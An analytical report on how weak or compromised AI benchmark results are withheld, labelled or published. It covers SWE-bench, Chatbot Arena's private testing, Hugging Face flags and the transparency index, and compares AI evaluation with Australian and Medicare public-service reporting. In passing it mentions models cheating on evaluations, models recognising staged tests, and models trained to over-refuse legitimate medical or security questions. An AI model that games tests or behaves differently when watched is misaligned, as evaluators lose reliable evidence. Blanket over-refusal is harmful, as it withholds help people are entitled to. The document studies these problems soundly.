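OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too, but at least two still reported it afterwards. This is a real case of withholding a weak measurement, although the scores OpenAI withheld were for its own models.

| Developer | Model | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | None given |
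| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| Ornith | Ornith-1.5-122B | 84.5% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic rows come from a table that R&D World compiled from the companies' launch documents in June 2026. LLM Reference, a directory of benchmark results, found the Ornith score in the developer's model card in November 2026. Two is a minimum. In June 2026, 99 of the 100 entries on a leaderboard for the benchmark were developers' own figures, according to Digital Applied, but some of those may predate OpenAI's announcement.

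OpenAI's decision therefore didn't end the use of the benchmark. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep using it, because its models held the top places. It may also have wanted to compare new models with old ones, or thought that its own checks for memorised answers made the scores usable. hugobowne's notes on the Mythos Preview system card describe one such check, in which a version of Claude looked for signs of memorisation.

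Anthropic published its scores with a warning instead of withholding them. It said in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised, but that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. The blogger ddxgz complained that Anthropic still published its full score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without identifying the flagged problems or giving the score without them. Readers therefore couldn't correct the score themselves.

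Ornith changed the scoring to mark solutions as wrong if the model had cheated. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's announcement influenced Ornith, because OpenAI had objected to faulty tests and contamination, not to cheating during the test. The independent evaluator Vals AI now labels its page on the benchmark "Archived Benchmark". It could have archived the benchmark because of the flaws or because the best scores were close to 100%.

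### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a leaderboard based on public votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On its scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead means winning just under 52%.

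In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only one score. From January to March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

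Keeping the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

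Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

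The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. In a summary, Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 versions, but in the main text they put it at about 50 points from 20 versions. These figures can't both come from the same assumptions. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions therefore implies a standard deviation of 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies 27.

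Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it reported that its own simulation with identical models produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, about a tenth of what the researchers had claimed. It added that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. The gain would roughly halve if another 3,000 votes from after the release counted equally with the first 3,000.

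An outside estimate falls between the two. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) calculated that, in a sample of 4,676 contests, the best of 27 versions would gain 32 to 56 points, depending on the scoring set-up. The gain should be smaller on the live site, where each model gets more votes.

Arena's figure is for identical models, so it measures only luck. Real versions differ, and a developer that tests 27 of them also learns which one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. The public benefits only if the developer releases the version that won. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was a version customised to appeal to voters, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann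 LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena chose to label some scores instead. It first promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Under the broader but vaguer policy that LMArena (2025) published that September, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is marked "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new votes. Developers could still test several versions and withdraw them, and the policy of Arena (2026) also allows this.

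The label corrects for luck once enough new votes arrive, but it doesn't show how many versions the developer tried. Willison argued that the discarded scores would also have helped people judge how good a company is at building useful models. The number of versions is private, so outsiders can't check whether developers tested fewer after Arena introduced the label.

Arena itself also withholds weak results. It doesn't list a model until the score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Under the 2026 policy, it also won't let anyone pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and it will publish the score at the end. A developer therefore can't use the wait for a stable score to avoid a bad result for a public model, though it can still do so for an unreleased model by withdrawing it before the score has stabilised.

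### Hidden models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models automatically. Users could report a model they suspected had been trained on the test questions. Hugging Face hid flagged models from the default view, but readers could tick a box to see them. This is close to the withholding at issue here, since the evaluator hid results it considered unreliable and readers could find out why.

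Developers had a lot to gain from contamination on this leaderboard because the scores were close together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another and found that the lead was too small to be statistically significant in 391 of them. A few memorised answers could therefore have moved a model up several places, whereas a flag hid it from most readers.

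Yang and Chen also calculated how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them gives a developer fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models would. In their examples, 27 similar versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. One of the three significant leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tried just three versions. They stress that their method can't show how many versions a developer actually tried.

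A researcher would need to know how often new models were contaminated before and after the rule to find out whether hiding flagged models changed developers' behaviour. A count of flags wouldn't be enough, because flags could fall if developers cleaned their training data, but also if they disguised the test questions better or if users stopped checking. Hugging Face also replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks in June 2024, which would have reduced contamination for a while whether or not it hid any models.

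### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tests the opposite approach by publishing bad marks. Researchers score AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about matters such as computing, labour practices and effects on the world. *GardenBench* (2026) describes its purpose as exposing and improving developers' disclosure.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | What changed |
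|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition, based on public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | New criteria and several new companies |

The 21-point rise in 2024 reflects real disclosure, since companies released information on an average of 16.6 criteria that they hadn't previously made public. The rise looks like a response to the low marks of 2023, but the researchers had also begun asking companies for the information directly, and some might have supplied it in 2023 if asked. The group of companies had changed as well.

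The fall of 18 points is just as hard to interpret. Companies may have become more secretive, perhaps because competition increased. But the new criteria covered areas such as data collection and monitoring, where companies may never have disclosed much. The new entrants included xAI, which shared the lowest score of 14, while IBM scored 95. A fairer comparison would use only the companies and criteria that stayed the same.

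The average score fell after two rounds of public scoring, so embarrassment alone is probably not enough to make companies disclose more. The 2025 edition suggests that large developers in the middle of the ranking avoid the harm of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. Publishing scores may therefore prompt companies to fix their worst gaps but not to improve further.

### The case for withholding and the case for a label

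The best argument for withholding weak results is that people keep repeating a bad number after its caveat has been dropped. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, spread without its harness label. Leech and colleagues similarly note that researchers kept using benchmarks long after their errors were well known. If an evaluator publishes no number, nobody can quote it without the warning. This matters most when the number is almost uninformative, as when one of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores had an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

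The best argument for publishing weak results, labeled as weak, is that withholding them removes the pressure to improve the test. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro after published scores had risen suspiciously fast, and Singh and colleagues relied partly on voting data that Arena had released. Outsiders could see how much the counting rule mattered because METR published its scores for Sol, even though it disowned them.

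When an independent evaluator withholds a result, readers also have nothing to compare with the developer's own score. Digital Applied reports that a Claude model scored 17.3 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's figures than on a standardised independent leaderboard. Differences between harnesses may explain much of that gap, but without the independent score readers would have seen only the higher figure.

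Warning labels can also become less effective. Leicht warns that people get used to alarming results if developers release their models anyway. If nearly every result carries a warning, developers also have little reason to avoid one.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by withholding the score but publishing a notice that it ran the test, what went wrong and how much access it had. Journalists then have no score to misquote, and there is still some pressure to repair the test. Developers also have less reason to limit access, because readers would learn if the evaluator had the model for only two days. The evaluator should set the quality standard before the test, so that neither side can adjust it after seeing the score. The notice would still not help someone who needs even a rough estimate of what the model can do.

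### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could compare the two approaches on a leaderboard with many developers. The organisers would randomly assign each developer, at sign-up, to one of two rules for results that miss a fixed quality standard. Under one rule, they would withhold the score and publish the reason. Under the other, they would publish the score with a warning. They would have to announce the rule before testing began, because developers decide how much access to give based on what they expect to happen.

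The main outcome would be whether a developer's next submission meets the standard. If 30% of developers meet it under one rule and 50% under the other, the organisers would need about 93 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also record how much access each developer gives, how many versions it tests privately and how many developers leave the leaderboard. If developers with weaker models give worse access when they know the organisers will withhold poor measurements, the incentive in the example above is real.

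A second experiment would show one group of readers a score with a warning, and another group only a notice that the evaluator had withheld the score. A week later, both groups would estimate how good the model is. The results would favor withholding if the first group remembered the score, forgot the warning and made worse estimates than the second. If the first group's estimates were better, the results would favor publishing even a weak score.

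The first experiment would work best with small developers of open models, because there are hundreds of them. Frontier companies are too few to randomise in this way, and they have more at stake in each result, so they might respond differently from small developers. An evaluator that works with frontier companies could instead alternate the two rules between rounds of testing and compare the access it receives, though collecting enough cases would take years.

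## How AI evaluation differs from performance reporting in public services

Governments have measured hospitals, schools and police for decades, and they handle unreliable results in different ways. Australia publishes imperfect figures about its public services and labels them as imperfect. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people, withholds a hospital's result when it is based on too few patients. Both are useful precedents for AI evaluation, although hospitals differ from AI models in ways that affect which approach works.

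### Australia's labels

The Productivity Commission, an Australian government research body, publishes the Report on Government Services every year. The report compares the national, state and territory governments on services such as schools, courts and hospitals, and senior officials from those governments oversee it. The Australian Treasury (2024) led a review of the report and counted 236 indicators in the 2024 edition, up from 94 in 1995.

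An indicator can contain several measures. The Commission gives each indicator one of four labels:

- the latest data for all measures are comparable and complete
- the latest data for at least one measure are comparable and complete
- no measure has data that are both comparable and complete
- there are no data, or nobody has developed a measure yet

In 2024, 130 indicators (55%) had the top label and 15 had the next one. The other 91 had one of the two lowest.

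The Productivity Commission's *Approach to performance reporting* (2016) defines data as comparable if people can use them to judge which government is performing better. This usually means every government collects the data in the same way and uses the same definitions. Data are complete if every government that provides the service has supplied them. A survey with too small a sample may count as "not comparable", so Australia can label and publish the kind of result that Medicare would leave out.

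These labels are more informative than Epoch AI's "Flawed" because the Commission defines them. But the third label applies both when one state hasn't supplied its figure, so readers can still compare the others, and when every state counts waiting times differently, so they can't compare any. Readers have to check the notes on each measure to find out which problem it has.

The labels also don't cover validity. An indicator can be comparable and complete and still be a poor measure of how good a service is. The Productivity Commission's *Report on Government Services 2026* (2026) instead addresses validity in its 13 guiding principles. For example, data should measure what they claim to measure, and the Commission should clearly identify any indirect measures. Data should also be accurate, recent, comparable, complete and understandable to people without statistical training.

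These principles can conflict, since the most recent data have often had the least checking. When they do, the Commission's policy is to publish "best available, albeit imperfect data, with caveats". The Productivity Commission's *Report on Government Services 2025* (2025) explains that publishing exposes the data to scrutiny and reveals what is missing, which helps governments develop better data. That edition limited the policy to data that were "fit for purpose", a condition that the 2026 wording omits.

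### Did the labels lead to repairs?

Publishing data labelled as weak has not reliably led governments to improve them. The Treasury found 28 indicators that had lacked fully comparable and complete data for at least ten years, including twelve in community services such as child protection and disability support. Another count found eight indicators that had gone ten years with no data or no agreed measure.

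Between 2019 and 2024, 19 indicators also lost the top label. Seven regained it within one or two years, but six had not done so after more than two. These counts cover only declines, so they don't show whether the report as a whole improved or got worse.

The way governments run the report helps explain the slow repairs. The committee has to reach a consensus, and then the governments concerned have to change how they collect data. The committee reported its progress to heads of government every three years but didn't publish those reports. Readers could therefore see from a low label that an indicator had a problem, but not who was supposed to fix it or by when.

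State and territory governments worried that casual readers would compare figures that the Commission had marked as not comparable. Some suggested separating those figures more clearly. The Treasury considered this a superficial fix because readers would still lack comparable data. Even so, clearer separation could reduce misreading while governments work to make the data comparable, which can take more than a decade.

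The Treasury also looked for evidence that the report had improved services. Officials said they used it to develop policy, set budgets and identify services that needed improvement, but the Treasury struggled to find cases where the report had been a key input to reform. The report's secretariat said it had supported some recent inquiries, including a clinical review of deaths around birth in Queensland.

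This doesn't show that the report had no effect. A reform usually has many causes, and people may ask questions because of a table of figures without crediting it for the answers. The Treasury attributed the report's limited influence to its having little analysis of which policies work. If that is right, better labels alone wouldn't have made it much more influential. The Treasury still concluded that the report's benefits outweighed its costs, which include about A$2.25 million a year for the Commission.

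According to the Productivity Commission's *Report on Government Services* (2025), the council of Australian treasurers agreed in November 2024 to all ten of the review's recommendations, including one to give priority to making indicators complete and comparable.

### Medicare's minimum number of cases

Medicare publishes results for hospitals and other providers on a website called Care Compare. If a provider has too few cases for a measure, the agency that runs Medicare leaves out the result and explains why in a footnote: "number of cases/patients is too few to report".

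The minimum depends on the measure. The table gives examples from *Medicare’s measurement of rural provider quality* (2025), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare. The percentages are the shares of providers with a published result in December 2024. The hospital figures exclude the smallest rural hospitals, which Medicare pays under a different system.

| Result | Minimum | Rural providers | Urban providers |
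|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmissions | 25 cases | 97% | 97% |
| Hospital patient survey | 25 completed surveys in a year | 80% | 89% |
| Nursing facility readmissions | 25 admissions | 74% | 87% |
| Home health patient survey | 70 completed surveys in two years | 58% | 40% |
| Hospice patient survey | 75 completed surveys in two years | 74% | 43% |
| Dialysis patient survey | 30 completed surveys over two survey periods | 17% | 33% |

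Rural home health agencies and hospices were more likely than urban ones to have a published result, so the minimums don't always leave rural patients with less information. The problem is greatest for small providers, whether rural or urban.

This is especially clear at critical access hospitals, the small and mostly rural hospitals that the table leaves out. Reporting is voluntary for these roughly 1,370 hospitals. In December 2024, 82% had a published readmission result, but only 23% had published patient-survey results. One hospital told MedPAC that it had received only one completed survey in several months. It found the survey useful for its own purposes but needed 25 completed surveys for a public result.

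Small rural providers also complain about the burden of reporting. Their staff often have several jobs, so collecting data takes time from treating patients and running the hospital. A hospital can do this work and still have too few cases for a public score. MedPAC acknowledges the burden but argues that every hospital should report publicly so that rural and urban patients have equal access to information. One way to reduce this conflict is to choose measures that work with few cases. In 2022, an advisory group of the National Quality Forum, which works on health care measurement, identified 37 suitable measures for rural providers.

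A Medicare result can be missing because the sample is too small, but also because the hospital does not offer the service, is exempt from reporting or chose to suppress the result. The footnotes help readers tell these cases apart, and a notice about a withheld AI score would help in the same way.

### How many cases are enough

Even with a minimum of 25 cases, readmission rates can vary a lot by chance. If one more patient out of 25 returns to hospital, the rate rises by four percentage points.

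In provider statistics, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between providers. Adams (2009) explains the formula in *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*:

reliability = variance between providers / (variance between providers + variance within a provider / number of cases)

Suppose that 15% of patients return to hospital on average, and that hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance between hospitals is 0.03² = 0.0009. Each patient either returns or doesn't, so the variance within a hospital is about 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. With 25 cases:

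reliability = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.1275/25) = 0.15

Only 15% of the variation in scores would reflect real differences between hospitals, and the other 85% would be luck. Researchers often want a reliability of at least 0.7. Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases this would take:

cases = (0.7/0.3) × (0.1275/0.0009) ≈ 331

Reliability also determines how far to trust an unusual score. Suppose a hospital's observed readmission rate is 24% and the average across hospitals is 15%. The best estimate of the hospital's true rate is 15% plus the 9-point difference multiplied by the reliability.

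| Cases | Reliability | Best estimate of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.15 | 16.4% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 18.7% |
| 331 | 0.70 | 21.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 22.9% |

A readmission rate of 24% among 25 patients is weak evidence that the hospital is worse than average, because an average hospital would have six or more readmissions about 16% of the time. Medicare reduces this problem in its readmission measure with a statistical model that pulls small hospitals' results towards the average.

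The number of cases needed depends on how much hospitals differ. If the standard deviation across hospitals were 6 points instead of 3, a reliability of 0.7 would take only about 83 cases, so a single minimum for every measure is crude. Medicare varied the minimum by measure in a payment scheme for doctors that it has since replaced. According to FindLaw's *Reliability of measures* (2025), which reproduces the regulation, most measures needed 20 cases, but a measure of spending needed 125 and one of hospital readmissions needed 200.

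From 2016, that scheme also gave a practice an "average" quality rating if none of its quality measures had enough cases. This protected small practices from penalties based on luck, but it also meant a practice expecting a bad score was better off with too few cases. Developers have the same incentive when an evaluator withholds failed tests.

### What publication did to hospitals and doctors

Publication can change what providers do. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared three groups of hospitals in Wisconsin. An employers' organization published the first group's results, the second group received private reports, and the third received none. Hospitals with published results did more to improve their care. This suggests that publicity motivates hospitals more than private feedback does, but the hospitals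 with published results were all in one part of the state, so other differences may have contributed.

Performance reporting has a longer history in heart surgery. New York began publishing death rates after bypass operations around 1990, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's bypass death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

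Surgeons could also improve their figures by avoiding the sickest patients. In Schneider and Epstein's (1996) survey of heart specialists in Pennsylvania, about 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with others and found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. It concluded that publishing the figures had made outcomes worse overall, especially for sicker patients.

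Other evidence is more favourable. Peterson and colleagues (1998) studied older patients in New York and found no sign that they had lost access to surgery, and death rates fell faster there than in the rest of the country. The studies used different patients and comparison groups, so it remains unclear how much harm doctors did by avoiding some patients. But they found that publication affected doctors, which is harder to establish for AI developers.

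From 2001, the government in England published ratings of health service organisations, from zero to three stars, and managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004.

Bevan and Hood also describe gaming. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some times to below that limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the four-hour waiting limit did not yet apply. An eye hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

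Some of the improvement was probably real. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that long waits for planned hospital treatment fell more in England than in Scotland, which didn't have the same regime. But Bevan and Hood argue that nobody could tell how much of the reported progress was real, because the government didn't audit the data systematically.

Although none of these studies compares labelling weak results with withholding them, they show that a published score can change behaviour, and not always for the better. In the AI equivalent of avoiding sick patients, a developer might train a model to refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request. Its safety score would rise, but people with legitimate questions about medicine or computer security would get less help.

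### Sampling error and validity

One claimed difference is that hospital results suffer mainly from small samples, while AI results suffer mainly from poor validity. This is roughly right for the main cases so far. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so it would easily meet a 25-case minimum despite its faulty tests and contamination. An Australian-style label might have revealed these flaws if it covered validity.

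The reliability formula also shows when sampling error matters for AI. If models' true success rates on a 500-task benchmark average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each model's errors are independent, the benchmark's reliability is 0.96. Among the leading models, the average might be 93% and the standard deviation 2 points, which gives a reliability of 0.75. The benchmark can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones very well, but it is less reliable for comparing the leading models with each other.

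A minimum number of tasks would be more useful for small tests. METR, for example, had only five tasks longer than 16 hours. A rule requiring 25 tasks near the estimated time horizon would have prevented it from publishing Sol's scores of 71 hours and more than 270 hours, even if Sol had never cheated.

AI evaluators can also collect more data more easily than Medicare can, by running a model thousands of times or writing more tasks. A small hospital can't increase its number of patients in the same way, so Medicare has to wait for data to accumulate. This is why it collects hospice surveys over two years. AI evaluation samples are often small because of limited time and money, so there is less reason to accept them permanently.

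The contrast is overstated for hospitals, because their results have validity problems too. Hospitals treat different patients, and adjusting for this depends on the hospitals' own records. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that New York hospitals began to record many more risk factors once the state published death rates. This made patients look sicker and the adjusted death rates look better. In Australia, the Commission generally doesn't adjust for differences between states, and leaves readers to judge how much geography or poverty contributed to a poor result.

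### Recognising the test

Medicare calculates readmission rates from ordinary care over a long period. Hospital staff know that the government counts readmissions, but they have no separate test during which they could behave differently. An AI evaluation is usually a staged test, which a model may recognise.

Hospitals behave more like AI models when they are measured over a set period instead of continuously. In 2003, the English government judged emergency departments partly on their performance during one week in March, which the departments knew about in advance. In a British Medical Association survey, about two thirds of departments reported temporary measures for that week, such as bringing in extra staff. The scores from that week were a poor guide to performance during the rest of the year.

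Even an unannounced inspection can change how staff behave once they notice the inspectors. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found that 7.03% of patients who arrived during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those who arrived in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but inspectors who looked only at their own visit would see slightly safer care than usual.

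The main distinction is therefore between staged tests and records of normal work, and both fields use both. OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks was a step towards using records of normal work. Measuring how often a released model misbehaves in real use would be closer to Medicare's method. This would remove most of the incentive to behave differently under test, since there would be no test to recognise. But the results would come too late to inform the decision to release the model, and evaluators would need the developer's private usage records.

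### Publishing the test

Medicare can publish in full how it calculates hospital readmission rates, because a hospital can't lower its rate just by reading the method. AI evaluators, by contrast, often keep their tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

School exams are closer to AI benchmarks. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used suspicious answer patterns to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year, for example by changing pupils' answers. Teachers can also prepare pupils for the exact questions that usually appear. In both cases, scores rise more than pupils' knowledge does.

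Publishing a health service measure also does some damage, because managers learn exactly where the threshold is. Ambulance services with an eight-minute response target, for example, knew which recorded times to alter so that they appeared to meet it. Bevan and Hood suggested making assessments less predictable, which has much the same benefits and drawbacks as keeping AI evaluation tasks private.

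Measures can stop being useful without anyone gaming them. Health officials call a measure "topped out" when almost every hospital scores close to the maximum. MedPAC suggests removing such measures to reduce the burden on providers. Australia's committee dropped or merged 89 indicators between 2016 and 2018. AI benchmarks reach this point much faster. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after about 18 months, whereas some Australian series go back 30 years.

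### Changes over time

Long data series let readers track the performance of public services even when figures aren't comparable between states. If two states count waiting times differently, the Commission advises readers to follow each state over time instead of comparing the two. This works as long as a state keeps the same method, because its error then stays roughly the same from year to year.

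AI models don't stay in use long enough for the delays found in public service reporting. OpenAI released Sol in June 2026 and Astra in September. Most of Medicare's hospital measures for the 2025 financial year describe care in 2023. A hospital can still learn from a two-year-old result because it has many of the same buildings, managers and procedures, but a two-year-old score for an AI model would often describe a product that few people still use. Ten years is a long time for an Australian indicator to keep a low label, but many AI benchmark scores would stop being useful in less than one.

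Developers last longer than their models, so evaluators could assess the company itself by tracking its practices over time, such as how often it corrects errors, how much access it gives testers, and how well its predictions before release match what happens afterwards. These records would be more useful for judging whether to trust a developer's next system card than for judging its next model.

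It can also be unclear what a public-service score describes. Medicare rates private insurance plans by contract, and the largest contract had over 1,000 members in each of 46 states. MedPAC doubts that such ratings accurately reflect a plan's quality in any one area. A score for an AI model has a similar problem when the developer sells the model with several levels of safeguards, because even a precise average may not describe what any particular customer gets.

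### Control over access

Medicare pays hospitals' bills, so it already has records of who was admitted and who was readmitted. It calculates about half of its 51 hospital measures from these records. A hospital that wanted to hide its readmissions from Medicare would have to stop claiming payment for them. No outside evaluator has a comparable source of information about AI models. Before a model is released, evaluators depend on whatever access the developer gives them.

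The contrast is weaker for the other half of Medicare's hospital measures, which depend on information the hospitals supply. In Australia, the governments being compared also help choose the indicators and supply much of the data. State and territory governments were a source for 25% of the data tables in the 2024 report. A state can therefore delay an unfavourable comparison by collecting its data differently from the other governments.

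Once a developer releases a model, outsiders may have better access to it than patients' groups have to a hospital. Anyone with an account can run a public benchmark on the model and compare the result with the developer's figure. Outsiders' access is most limited before release, when a warning could have the most effect. Even after release, they have limited ability to test the model without its safeguards or to see its internal reasoning and records of real use.

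### Who must report

Congress requires Medicare to collect quality data from most kinds of providers, and providers that don't comply lose money. A hospice that fails to report, for example, loses 4 percentage points from its annual payment increase. AI developers published system cards for years without any legal duty, but lawmakers have begun to impose one.

The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 also requires US federal agencies to describe how they will check their performance data, how accurate the data need to be, what limitations the data have and how the agencies will compensate for those limitations. The table compares this duty with two laws on AI.

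| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Duty to explain weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GPRA Modernization Act | Federal agencies | Public plans and results for their goals | Explicit: name the limitations of the data and the response to them |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluation methods and results, for the AI Office on request | Partial: describe the method for identifying limitations |
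| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Indirect: no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |

The EU's duty covers more technical detail than California's, but the public may never see that detail. A voluntary code of practice asks developers for more, including valid, reproducible evaluations. Developers that sign it also send the AI Office a report on each model, but they must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

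California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish the results of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it has to describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, which resembles Medicare's footnotes. The law doesn't require a margin of error, an account of cheating or an estimate of how often the model recognised a test. A developer that relied on a test it knew was worthless might break the ban on misleading statements, but one that only left out a limitation could argue that its summary was accurate. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's approach, takes effect in January 2027.

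A legal duty to explain weaknesses doesn't ensure good explanations. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six agencies in 2015 and found gaps in what they told the public about the quality of their data. Agencies have had longer than AI developers to learn how to report data quality, and their data are often simpler.

Reporting requirements also achieve less when those reporting can choose the measures. In one Medicare programme, clinicians choose a few measures from a list of hundreds. In 2022, 94% of the clinicians it covered submitted data, but MedPAC has recommended abolishing the programme, partly because it is hard to compare clinicians who chose different measures. AI developers similarly choose which benchmarks to put in a system card. If a law required them to report results but specified no common tests, most developers could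 comply and their results could still be hard to compare.

Penalties also differ. A hospice that doesn't report loses roughly 4% of its Medicare payments. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, which a developer might accept to keep a damaging result out of the news.
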